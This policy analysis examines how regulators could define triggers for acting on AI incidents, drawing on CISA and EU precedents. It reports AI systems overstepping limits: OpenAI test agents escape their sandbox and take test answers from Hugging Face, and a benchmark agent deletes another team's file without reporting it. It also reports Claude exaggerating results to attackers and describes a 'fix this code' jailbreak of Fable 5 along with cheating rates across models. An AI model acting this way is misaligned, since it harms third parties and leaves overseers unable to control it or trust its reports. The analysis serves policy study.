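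The original directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months for older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the security company Tenable's guide to the directive that replaced it in June 2026. Under the new rules, whether a flaw is listed in the catalogue is only one of four factors. The others are whether outsiders can reach the affected machine, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the deadlines as 3 to 60 days, although the lowest-risk flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. Agencies must meet the full timetable from early December 2026.

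If a listed flaw gives an attacker total control of an exposed machine, a federal agency has three days to fix it and must check whether an intruder has already got in. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that a flaw outside the catalogue can be just as urgent if it is exposed, gives total control and is open to automated attack. After more than four years of using observed exploitation as its main trigger, CISA has therefore stopped waiting for it in some of the worst cases. In its notice announcing the change, CISA (2026) said that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and an attack.

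This stricter rule affects few flaws. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the scheme at one large agency, 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

The catalogue has few known false positives, though others may have gone unnoticed or unreported. CISA (2025) listed a flaw in Google's Chromium browser software in May 2025 and withdrew it three weeks later, after learning that nobody had exploited it. CISA (2023) removed five entries at once for insufficient evidence. By comparison, KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions between January and 27 November 2026.

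The third condition causes false negatives. runZero, a security company, points out that flaws with no realistic remedy never enter the catalogue. If a central part of Windows had an unfixable flaw, CISA could hardly order the government to stop using it.

The process can be slow. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to attack servers at East Asian universities. On one server, the agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping a medical imaging tool to exploiting an unknown flaw in it. Amazon found a full record of the attack on 10 September 2026 and published its findings on 20 November. CISA listed the flaw on 23 November, 74 days after Amazon's discovery, and gave agencies three days to patch it.

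### The EU's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities

CISA's catalogue lists vulnerabilities for software users to fix, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a reporting duty on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to notify the authorities of any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products with digital elements on the EU market. The definition, quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), requires "reliable evidence" that a "malicious actor" has exploited the vulnerability on someone else's system without permission.

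Under the deadlines described by Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation being available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that opened on the day the duty began. Most of the Act's other duties start in December 2027, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) explains that the reporting duty already covers products sold before then.

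The weak point of this trigger is the word "aware". Under European Commission guidance published in July 2026, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment has established the exploitation with a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the Act, the new platform does not yet record when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. An authority checking whether a manufacturer met the 24-hour deadline therefore has to rely on the manufacturer's own records.

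The first team to receive a report can also delay sharing it with other countries on justified cybersecurity grounds, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. This is sensible when no fix exists yet, because more attackers could learn about the flaw from a leak.

CISA lists a flaw only once there is a clear remedy, whereas the EU's reporting deadlines start with the exploitation and only the final report waits for a remedy. An AI trigger should follow the EU's approach because many weaknesses in AI models are never completely fixed.

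### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A CVE number usually refers to one mistake in one product, and a patch replaces the faulty code. A jailbreak is harder to delimit, because if a developer trains a model to refuse one wording, another may still work, and it can be hard to tell whether that is the old weakness or a new one. A law that copied CISA's three conditions word for word would leave out many of the most serious AI weaknesses, because they have neither an agreed identifier nor a clear remedy.

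A drafter could instead ask for a clear step that reduces the danger, such as switching off a feature or limiting it to vetted customers. Developers who host their own models can make the change for everyone at once, while makers of ordinary software have to wait for their customers to install a fix. Tenable cites a Verizon report in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fix vulnerabilities fully, and completely fixed only 26% of those in CISA's catalogue during 2025. But nobody can recall the copies of a model whose weights are public, so the step has to be something else, such as warning likely victims.

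People in software security can also tell an attack from a defence simply by asking whether the system's owner gave permission. The content alone is often not enough to tell them apart. For example, a list of the flaws in a hospital's network is equally useful to the hospital and to an intruder. The agents in the Amazon case ran on Cairn, an open-source framework built for penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems to find weak spots.

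Permission would be a good test for AI too, but the developer and the target each hold only part of the evidence. The developer sees the requests but may not know whether the target agreed to them. The target knows it did not agree but often cannot tell which model the intruder used. A trigger that relies on permission therefore needs evidence from both.

Finally, a software flaw is normally in the victim's own system, so fixing it protects the victim. An AI model is more often the attacker's tool. Restricting the model does little good if the attacker can switch to another that works as well, and may take a useful tool away from defenders. Before restricting a model, an authority should therefore compare it with what other available models and tools can already do.

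### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed or nearly undressed. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 images an hour.

No authority had to investigate whether the images existed, because anyone could see and count them. A researcher can classify what an image shows, but usually can't tell whether the person in it consented. When thousands of strangers are replying to other people's photographs, it is safe to assume that most of the people pictured did not consent. Even so, a legal threshold of, say, 1,000 non-consensual images would need a rule for estimating how many images qualify.

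Governments responded within weeks:

- On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about the images.
- On 8 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok.
- On 10 and 11 January, Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok.
- On 12 January, the British media regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January, California's attorney general opened another, and sent a cease-and-desist letter two days later.
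- On 26 January, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in its public replies. On 14 January, it announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia lifted its block on Grok later that month, and Indonesia followed on 1 February.

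These authorities used existing laws on online platforms, indecent material and consumer protection, so they didn't need a trigger designed for AI. Although the evidence was nearly as strong as it could be, the first country blocked the tool only after roughly two weeks and probably hundreds of thousands of images. A trigger based on the rate of complaints, or on a sample of Grok's public posts, could have fired within a day or two. Switching off one image feature is a mild and reversible measure, so the authority could have accepted a fairly high risk of a false positive.

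### The espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Almost all the evidence in the second case was privately held. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or made up the results it reported to the attackers.

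Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but the public heard nothing for about two months. The published account contained none of the technical traces that security teams usually share to help others look for the same intruder. Some outside researchers complained that they could not check the account, and China denied involvement.

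The case is still good evidence that a real attacker used the model, because Anthropic had little to gain from announcing that spies had used its product. The attribution to China and the estimate of 80 to 90% are harder to accept on the company's word. A trigger should depend on facts that two parties can confirm, for example through matching logs from Anthropic and a victim, and should not require the authority to name the attacker.

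The official response was mild. The Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and the company appeared at a hearing in December. California's reporting duty did not begin until January 2026, and it probably would not have covered the campaign anyway, since nobody was hurt and Claude did not deceive Anthropic to get around its controls. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, the case escalated immediately. But suspending Claude Code would have been hard to justify, because Anthropic had already closed the accounts and many people were using the same tool for legitimate programming and security work.

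### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a July 2026 case in which the "attacker" was the AI system. Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards switched off.

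The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the agents got out through an unknown software flaw, reached Hugging Face and took the answers to the test, apparently without anyone telling them to. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Hugging Face's security team had already independently detected the intrusion and begun to contain it. Two organisations therefore had evidence of the same event, which is better than in the Claude Code case.

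Surprisingly, OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of this under state law. Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a "critical safety incident" identically. (New York's law was not yet in force.) Three of the four categories require bodily injury or a catastrophe, and there was neither. The fourth, deception by a model, has three elements, and the incident has to meet all of them:

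- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents did bypass restrictions and try to complete the test with stolen answers, but public accounts do not reveal whether they tried to hide it.
- This must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was running a test, but of hacking ability in a closed environment, and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this element.
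- It must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the financial damage was limited and the incident was a long way from mass injury.

They conclude only that a duty to report is doubtful, and the facts support little more than that. A company's lawyers would have a reasonable case for not reporting, which is enough to make the trigger unreliable, even though one could argue that a model which escapes from its test environment and attacks a third party has demonstrated a greater risk, however much damage it did on that occasion. Several of the elements also depend on facts that would emerge only from an investigation, so those facts must be established before the law requires the report that might provide them.

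The software security rules would not have handled the incident much better. The EU's definition requires a "malicious actor", and it is unsettled whether an AI agent pursuing a test score counts as one. Brombach adds that incidents confined to a manufacturer's development or internal systems matter under the Cyber Resilience Act only if they could compromise products in use. A trigger for AI should instead cover any entry into a system without its owner's permission, regardless of who or what intended it.

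The official response was mostly questions from the European Commission and proposals to widen SB 53. Even a mandatory report under state law would have left out most of what Arnold and Llerena want to know, such as how secure the test environment was, how much the task pushed the agents towards breaking the rules, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach.

### Hoaxes, rivals and harmless demonstrations

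False reports can get through even an established system. In 2022 CISA listed a flaw in a D-Link router that had a CVE number and appeared in reputable threat reports. Vumetric's *A year on, CISA realizes debunked vuln actually a dud* (2023) recounts that in December 2022 Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck examined the supporting proof and called the vulnerability fake. CISA removed it a year later. The apparent confirmations may all have come from one bad report, so an authority should count only independent observations.

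Faking an AI incident is easier still, because anyone can edit a screenshot of a conversation. An authority should treat a screenshot as unverified until the developer's server logs confirm it or a new run reproduces the behavior. AI has also made convincing reports easy to write. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for finding flaws) at the end of January 2026, after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written submissions.

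A genuine demonstration can still be weak evidence of danger. For example, a model might explain how to make a poison in a way that alarms a journalist but wouldn't worry a chemist, because the explanation leaves out the difficult step or appears in any textbook. CISA avoids this problem by ignoring demonstrations. An authority concerned about weapons can't safely do that, so it needs an expert to judge whether the output would work, and a comparison with what a search engine or an older model provides.

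Competitors have both a motive to report weaknesses in a rival's model and the staff to find them. Their reports may be accurate, and an authority that rejected them would lose some of its best-informed sources. Selective testing is a bigger danger than inaccurate reports. Suppose a company tests five models, finds the same weakness in all of them, and reports only its main rival's model. The authority might then suspend that model and drive customers to four others with the same weakness. It should require companies that file reports to declare their interests, submit records of all their attempts, and run the same test on their own models.

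CISA's process is a partial precedent. In May 2026, CISA released a form that lets organisations nominate flaws for the catalogue (CISA, 2026). Each nomination needs a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and guidance on mitigation, and the evidence matters more than who sends it.

### Developers who do not look and attackers nobody sees

A developer that monitors its users carefully will find more misuse than one that doesn't. If an authority restricts models according to the number of reported attacks, the careless developer will look safer. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because it was watching for such activity. Arnold and Llerena describe a related problem with risk assessments. If a company only has to report what an assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

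Attackers who hide their activity add to the undercount. Amazon learned about the university attack because the intruder left a server, including its whole history, open to the internet without a login. Better-organised attackers don't do that. Victims also often fail to notice intrusions. ComplexDiscovery reports that when Anthropic contacted two organisations that its models had entered by mistake during tests, neither had detected the intrusion.

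If defenders notice one attack in ten (an invented figure), there is a 12% chance that they will have noticed none after 20 attacks (0.9^20). Seeing no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and even weaker if the most skilled attackers are also the best at hiding. An authority can act on observed exploitation, but it should not require such evidence before acting where the danger is severe.

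### Which remedies would help

Independent reproduction is the best protection against hoaxes and exaggerated demonstrations. It would have caught the D-Link error, if someone had been required to act on the result. It is much less useful for establishing what happened in a past attack. A second team could confirm that Claude Code could do the espionage work, but not that a Chinese group had used it that way. Preserved logs are more useful than a new experiment for investigating past events.

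Protected disclosure lets people report a danger without losing their jobs or being sued, but it only helps if someone has looked for the danger. If Hugging Face had missed the July intrusion, OpenAI's staff might have been the only people who knew about it. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across evidence of such a risk may not qualify. Outside researchers need protection too, because their tests may break a developer's terms of service.

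Near-miss reporting would have covered the Hugging Face incident earlier, when the agents got out of the test environment but before they reached anyone else. Gomez and colleagues point to aviation, where international rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. American pilots can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential NASA scheme, which excludes accidents and crimes. The Cyber Resilience Act also provides for voluntary near-miss reports, but Markovic writes that the EU's platform won't accept them until a later phase.

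No-blame reporting conflicts with triggers. If a near-miss report can lead to a suspension, companies will stop filing voluntary reports and interpret any mandatory duty as narrowly as they can. An authority could promise not to restrict a model on the basis of a report alone, while remaining free to act on the same facts if they come from another source. The promise should not apply to a severe and continuing danger. Arnold and Llerena suggest lighter measures that would also reduce the burden of reporting, including periodic reports for less urgent events and a short initial notice followed by details once the developer has dealt with the problem.

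Penalties deter concealment only if the expected penalty exceeds what a company gains by keeping quiet. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer €50 million in lost sales, and the authority has a 20% chance of discovering a concealed incident. The fine would have to be more than €250 million, since 0.2 × 250 = 50. *The €15 Million Question* (2026) gives the maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That reaches €250 million only for a company with a turnover of at least €10 billion. SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty in the same example would be at most $200,000 per violation.

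When the duty depends on what a company knows, higher fines make ignorance more attractive. A law should therefore require a minimum level of monitoring, make developers keep their logs for a fixed period, and let the authority inspect a random sample. Inspections also reduce the need for very large fines. If they raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, a fine of just over €100 million would be enough.

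## A worked case, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, offline worldwide for almost three weeks. The department was responding to a demonstration by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed some of the model's safeguards, and it did not wait for a confirmed attack. No law or policy had established in advance that such a bypass would lead to a suspension.

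### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

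On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' findings. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal letter came shortly after 5 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

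In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report on the text, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also applied to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans.

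### What the government knew and what it published

Commerce published neither the letter nor the evidence behind it. The best public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received a copy from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

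There was much less evidence for a claim that the bypass had been put to real use. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

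Officials explained the suspension mostly in posts and interviews. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when pressed, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that makes such assessments. CAISI's opinion comes second-hand from Anthropic, which says the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

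The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company privately that it now needs an export licence. Commerce has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. But the order covered foreigners from every country, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

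It is also doubtful that answering a prompt counts as an export, because the user never receives the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority plausible, partly because dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on this point.

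### The case for acting quickly

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, so anyone who fully bypassed the filters would have an attack tool that no competitor offered. Two days after release, Amazon reported a way through part of them.

A narrow bypass may also lead to a broader one. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, cited in the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Officials could not know that Friday how far Amazon's method could be extended. If they thought there was even a small chance that a hostile group could use it to attack a power grid, a short pause was worth a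 good deal of lost business. They said they had first asked for a voluntary fix.

Officials also had a reason for treating Fable differently from its competitors. They told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This weakens the suspicion that the order was only a way to punish Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. It doesn't eliminate that suspicion, since the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order as vindication.

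### The case that the bypass added nothing

Anthropic had a great deal to lose, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and the order had switched off its best product. Its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Its main evidence is still the right kind, because it compares the bypass with what was already available. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Five were older or smaller Claude models, two were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and one was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If an attacker could get the same code from any of these, removing Fable 5 did not protect anyone from that code.

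Moussouris supports this reading and regards the behaviour as ordinary defensive work, because people who fix software need to find flaws and test their patches. She says Anthropic is not paying her, in an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), but Anthropic chose her as a reader, and she appears to have been the only outside expert to see the report. Dozens of other security specialists signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models are good at this work but not uniquely good, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their opinion of the model is useful, but their opinion of the bypass carries less weight because they had not read the report.

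Fable 5 also seems to have been harder to jailbreak than the models that stayed on sale. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 11 techniques from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut testing short, so the true number for Fable 5 is probably higher. One bypass of a stronger model could also matter more than many bypasses of a weaker one.

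Anthropic's post names the eight models in its comparison but gives no prompts, success rates or numbers of attempts, so an outsider cannot repeat the test. The company's first account was also incomplete. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, but did not mention any exploit code.

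The biggest gap in the test is that it only showed other models could produce what was in Amazon's report, which used known or planted flaws. The government was presumably worried that the same technique would work on harder targets, where Fable might succeed and the other models would fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe a test on harder targets.

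### How access came back

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether other public models had the same capability, and what criteria Commerce would use to lift the restriction. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

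On that date Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained suspended. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number of approved organisations at more than 100. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

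Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, as Moussouris had warned any fix would. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration. So if Anthropic's comparison is correct, the fix did little to keep that particular code from an attacker.

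Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan lists three commitments from the letter of withdrawal: Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

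### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is bad enough to act on. In early July it published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Output at the level of a human expert, with severe consequences if misused, scores 4. A score of zero ends the assessment at the lowest level.
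- Breadth is the number of different targets or attacks the technique works on. One that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the worked examples, in which a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4 and a database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

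Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and scores this as severe. Measured against today's tools, the same output would give no capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's test results, the Amazon bypass would also score CJS-0.

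### Could a law use the scale?

A law allowing Commerce to suspend a model after a jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher would be better than what happened in June, because both sides would at least have known what they were arguing about. But the wording would need work. Under the discoverability criterion, a technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The prompt "Fix this code" is extremely easy to guess, but Amazon reported it privately, so one careful assessor could give it the full score and another zero.

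Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that a scale for scoring jailbreaks will lack credibility if the companies it judges own it, and recommends that the work join an existing effort at OWASP, a software security organisation. The writer helped found that effort and so has an interest in it, but the objection is sound. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and try them on models from across the industry, which would have produced the evidence missing in the Fable case. CNAS's proposed scale also considers whether a jailbreak keeps working through long agentic tasks, which is not one of Anthropic's four axes.

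A more serious problem is that the baseline moves. A jailbreak's capability gain can fall to zero because defenders have learned to detect and patch the flaws it finds, as with Log4Shell, in which case the danger has fallen too. But it can also fall to zero because several other models have become equally good at attacking. Suppose a jailbreak in January gets a model to do something no other tool can do, and scores 4. By July, five competing models can do it without a jailbreak, so the same jailbreak scores zero, although attackers have more ways to do harm than before. A trigger that relied on this score would stop firing as the danger spread. A developer could also help lower its own scores by releasing capable models, since five of the eight models in Anthropic's comparison were Anthropic's own.

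The low score would still correctly measure whether restricting this one model would help. An authority should therefore keep a second score, measured against the tools available on a fixed date. If the first score is low and the second is high, suspending one product is pointless, but the authority may need to act on the whole group of models or warn likely victims.

Anthropic gains from writing the scale. It had just lost its main product over what it called a narrow jailbreak when it proposed a standard under which narrow jailbreaks tend to score low. The rule against lowering a level is a constraint, but a company can still score the axes low in the first place. Anthropic does call the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism, and few outsiders know as much about how jailbreaks work. A legislature could reasonably borrow the four axes but give somebody else the scoring and the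 power to raise a level.

### Which parts of a trigger were missing

Set against the six parts of a trigger, the June order looks like this:

| Part | What there was in June 2026 | Missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Apparently a bypass of safeguards on a model with Mythos-level hacking ability, but the order did not say so | Yes |
| Threshold | No stated level of ability or severity | Yes |
| Rule of evidence | No stated standard of proof; Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence | Yes |
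| Decision-maker | The Commerce Secretary | No |
| Response | A licence requirement for access by foreign nationals | No, though it shut out everyone |
| Release condition | None in the order; commitments emerged when the controls ended | Yes |

The person who signed the order may not have made the decision. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials made the decision and President Trump approved it. Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review the order, and said the law did not require them to.

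Strictly speaking, the order can't have been a false positive, because there was no trigger for the model to meet. Judging by the published evidence, though, the bypass probably would not have given foreign attackers hacking abilities they could not get elsewhere, which was the danger officials described. The eight-model comparison and Moussouris's reading of the report both support this conclusion, and the government has offered no technical findings against them. The lifting of the controls adds little evidence for it, because officials may have decided that the new classifier and the commitments had reduced a real risk.

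That verdict covers only Amazon's bypass. Someone might soon have broken Fable 5's safeguards more completely, and the AI Security Institute's quick progress is a reason to take that possibility seriously. The government may also hold evidence it has not released. CAISI could settle much of the dispute by testing Amazon's method with the June version of Fable 5 and the eight other models, on difficult flaws new to all of them, and publishing the success rates. If Fable 5 did no better than the rest, the suspension was based on a mistaken view of the danger. If it found flaws that the others missed, Commerce was right to worry, and Anthropic's comparison used targets that were too easy.

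## Using the same anomaly in several models as the trigger

In the Fable 5 dispute, some of the best evidence came from running Amazon's demonstration on eight other models. An authority can also start with such a comparison. If many models show the same unexpected behaviour, the cause is probably something they share, such as training data, a piece of software or the test itself. If only one model does, the cause is more likely to be specific to that model.

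A Russian propaganda network called Pravda may have caused the same anomaly in several models. Gomez and colleagues describe how it used more than 280 websites to get false stories into AI training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten major chatbots and found that they repeated the network's stories 33% of the time. Ten unrelated faults seem unlikely to explain that result. But an authority would still want to compare that rate with how often the same chatbots repeat false claims that no such network has promoted.

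No AI law in force appears to use either kind of comparison as a trigger. The EU AI Act refers to risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but Gomez and colleagues find no method in it for detecting a pattern. California's SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, and DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, provides for this only within a single firm. Anyone writing such a trigger will therefore have to design most of the procedure.

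### Describing the anomaly and matching the tests

Two organisations that both measure "cheating" may be measuring different things. The AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Gray Swan, an AI security company, uses a looser definition that covers interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, and overstepping a limit (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. Under the institute's definition, that might count only if the instructions had ruled it out. Organisations therefore need to agree on a description of the behaviour before anyone can compare or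 pool their results.

The next step is to give every model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a good public example. It tests 20 models for cheating in 25 scenarios and keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The rates differ enormously:

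| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
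| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of this table. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An authority looking for outliers also has to allow for the number of models. If it flags any model whose result would occur by chance 5% of the time, then with 20 models it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of flagging at least one, even if they all have the same true rate.

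These averages are less useful for finding a common cause, because they don't show whether the models cheated in the same scenarios. If two models each cheat in 5 of the 25 scenarios, chance alone would give them about one in common. All five would match by chance only about once in 53,000 times, so if they did match, the authority should look closely at those scenarios and at what the two developers share. Gray Swan publishes its results by environment, so outside researchers could make a rough start on this comparison.

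### How much agreement to expect

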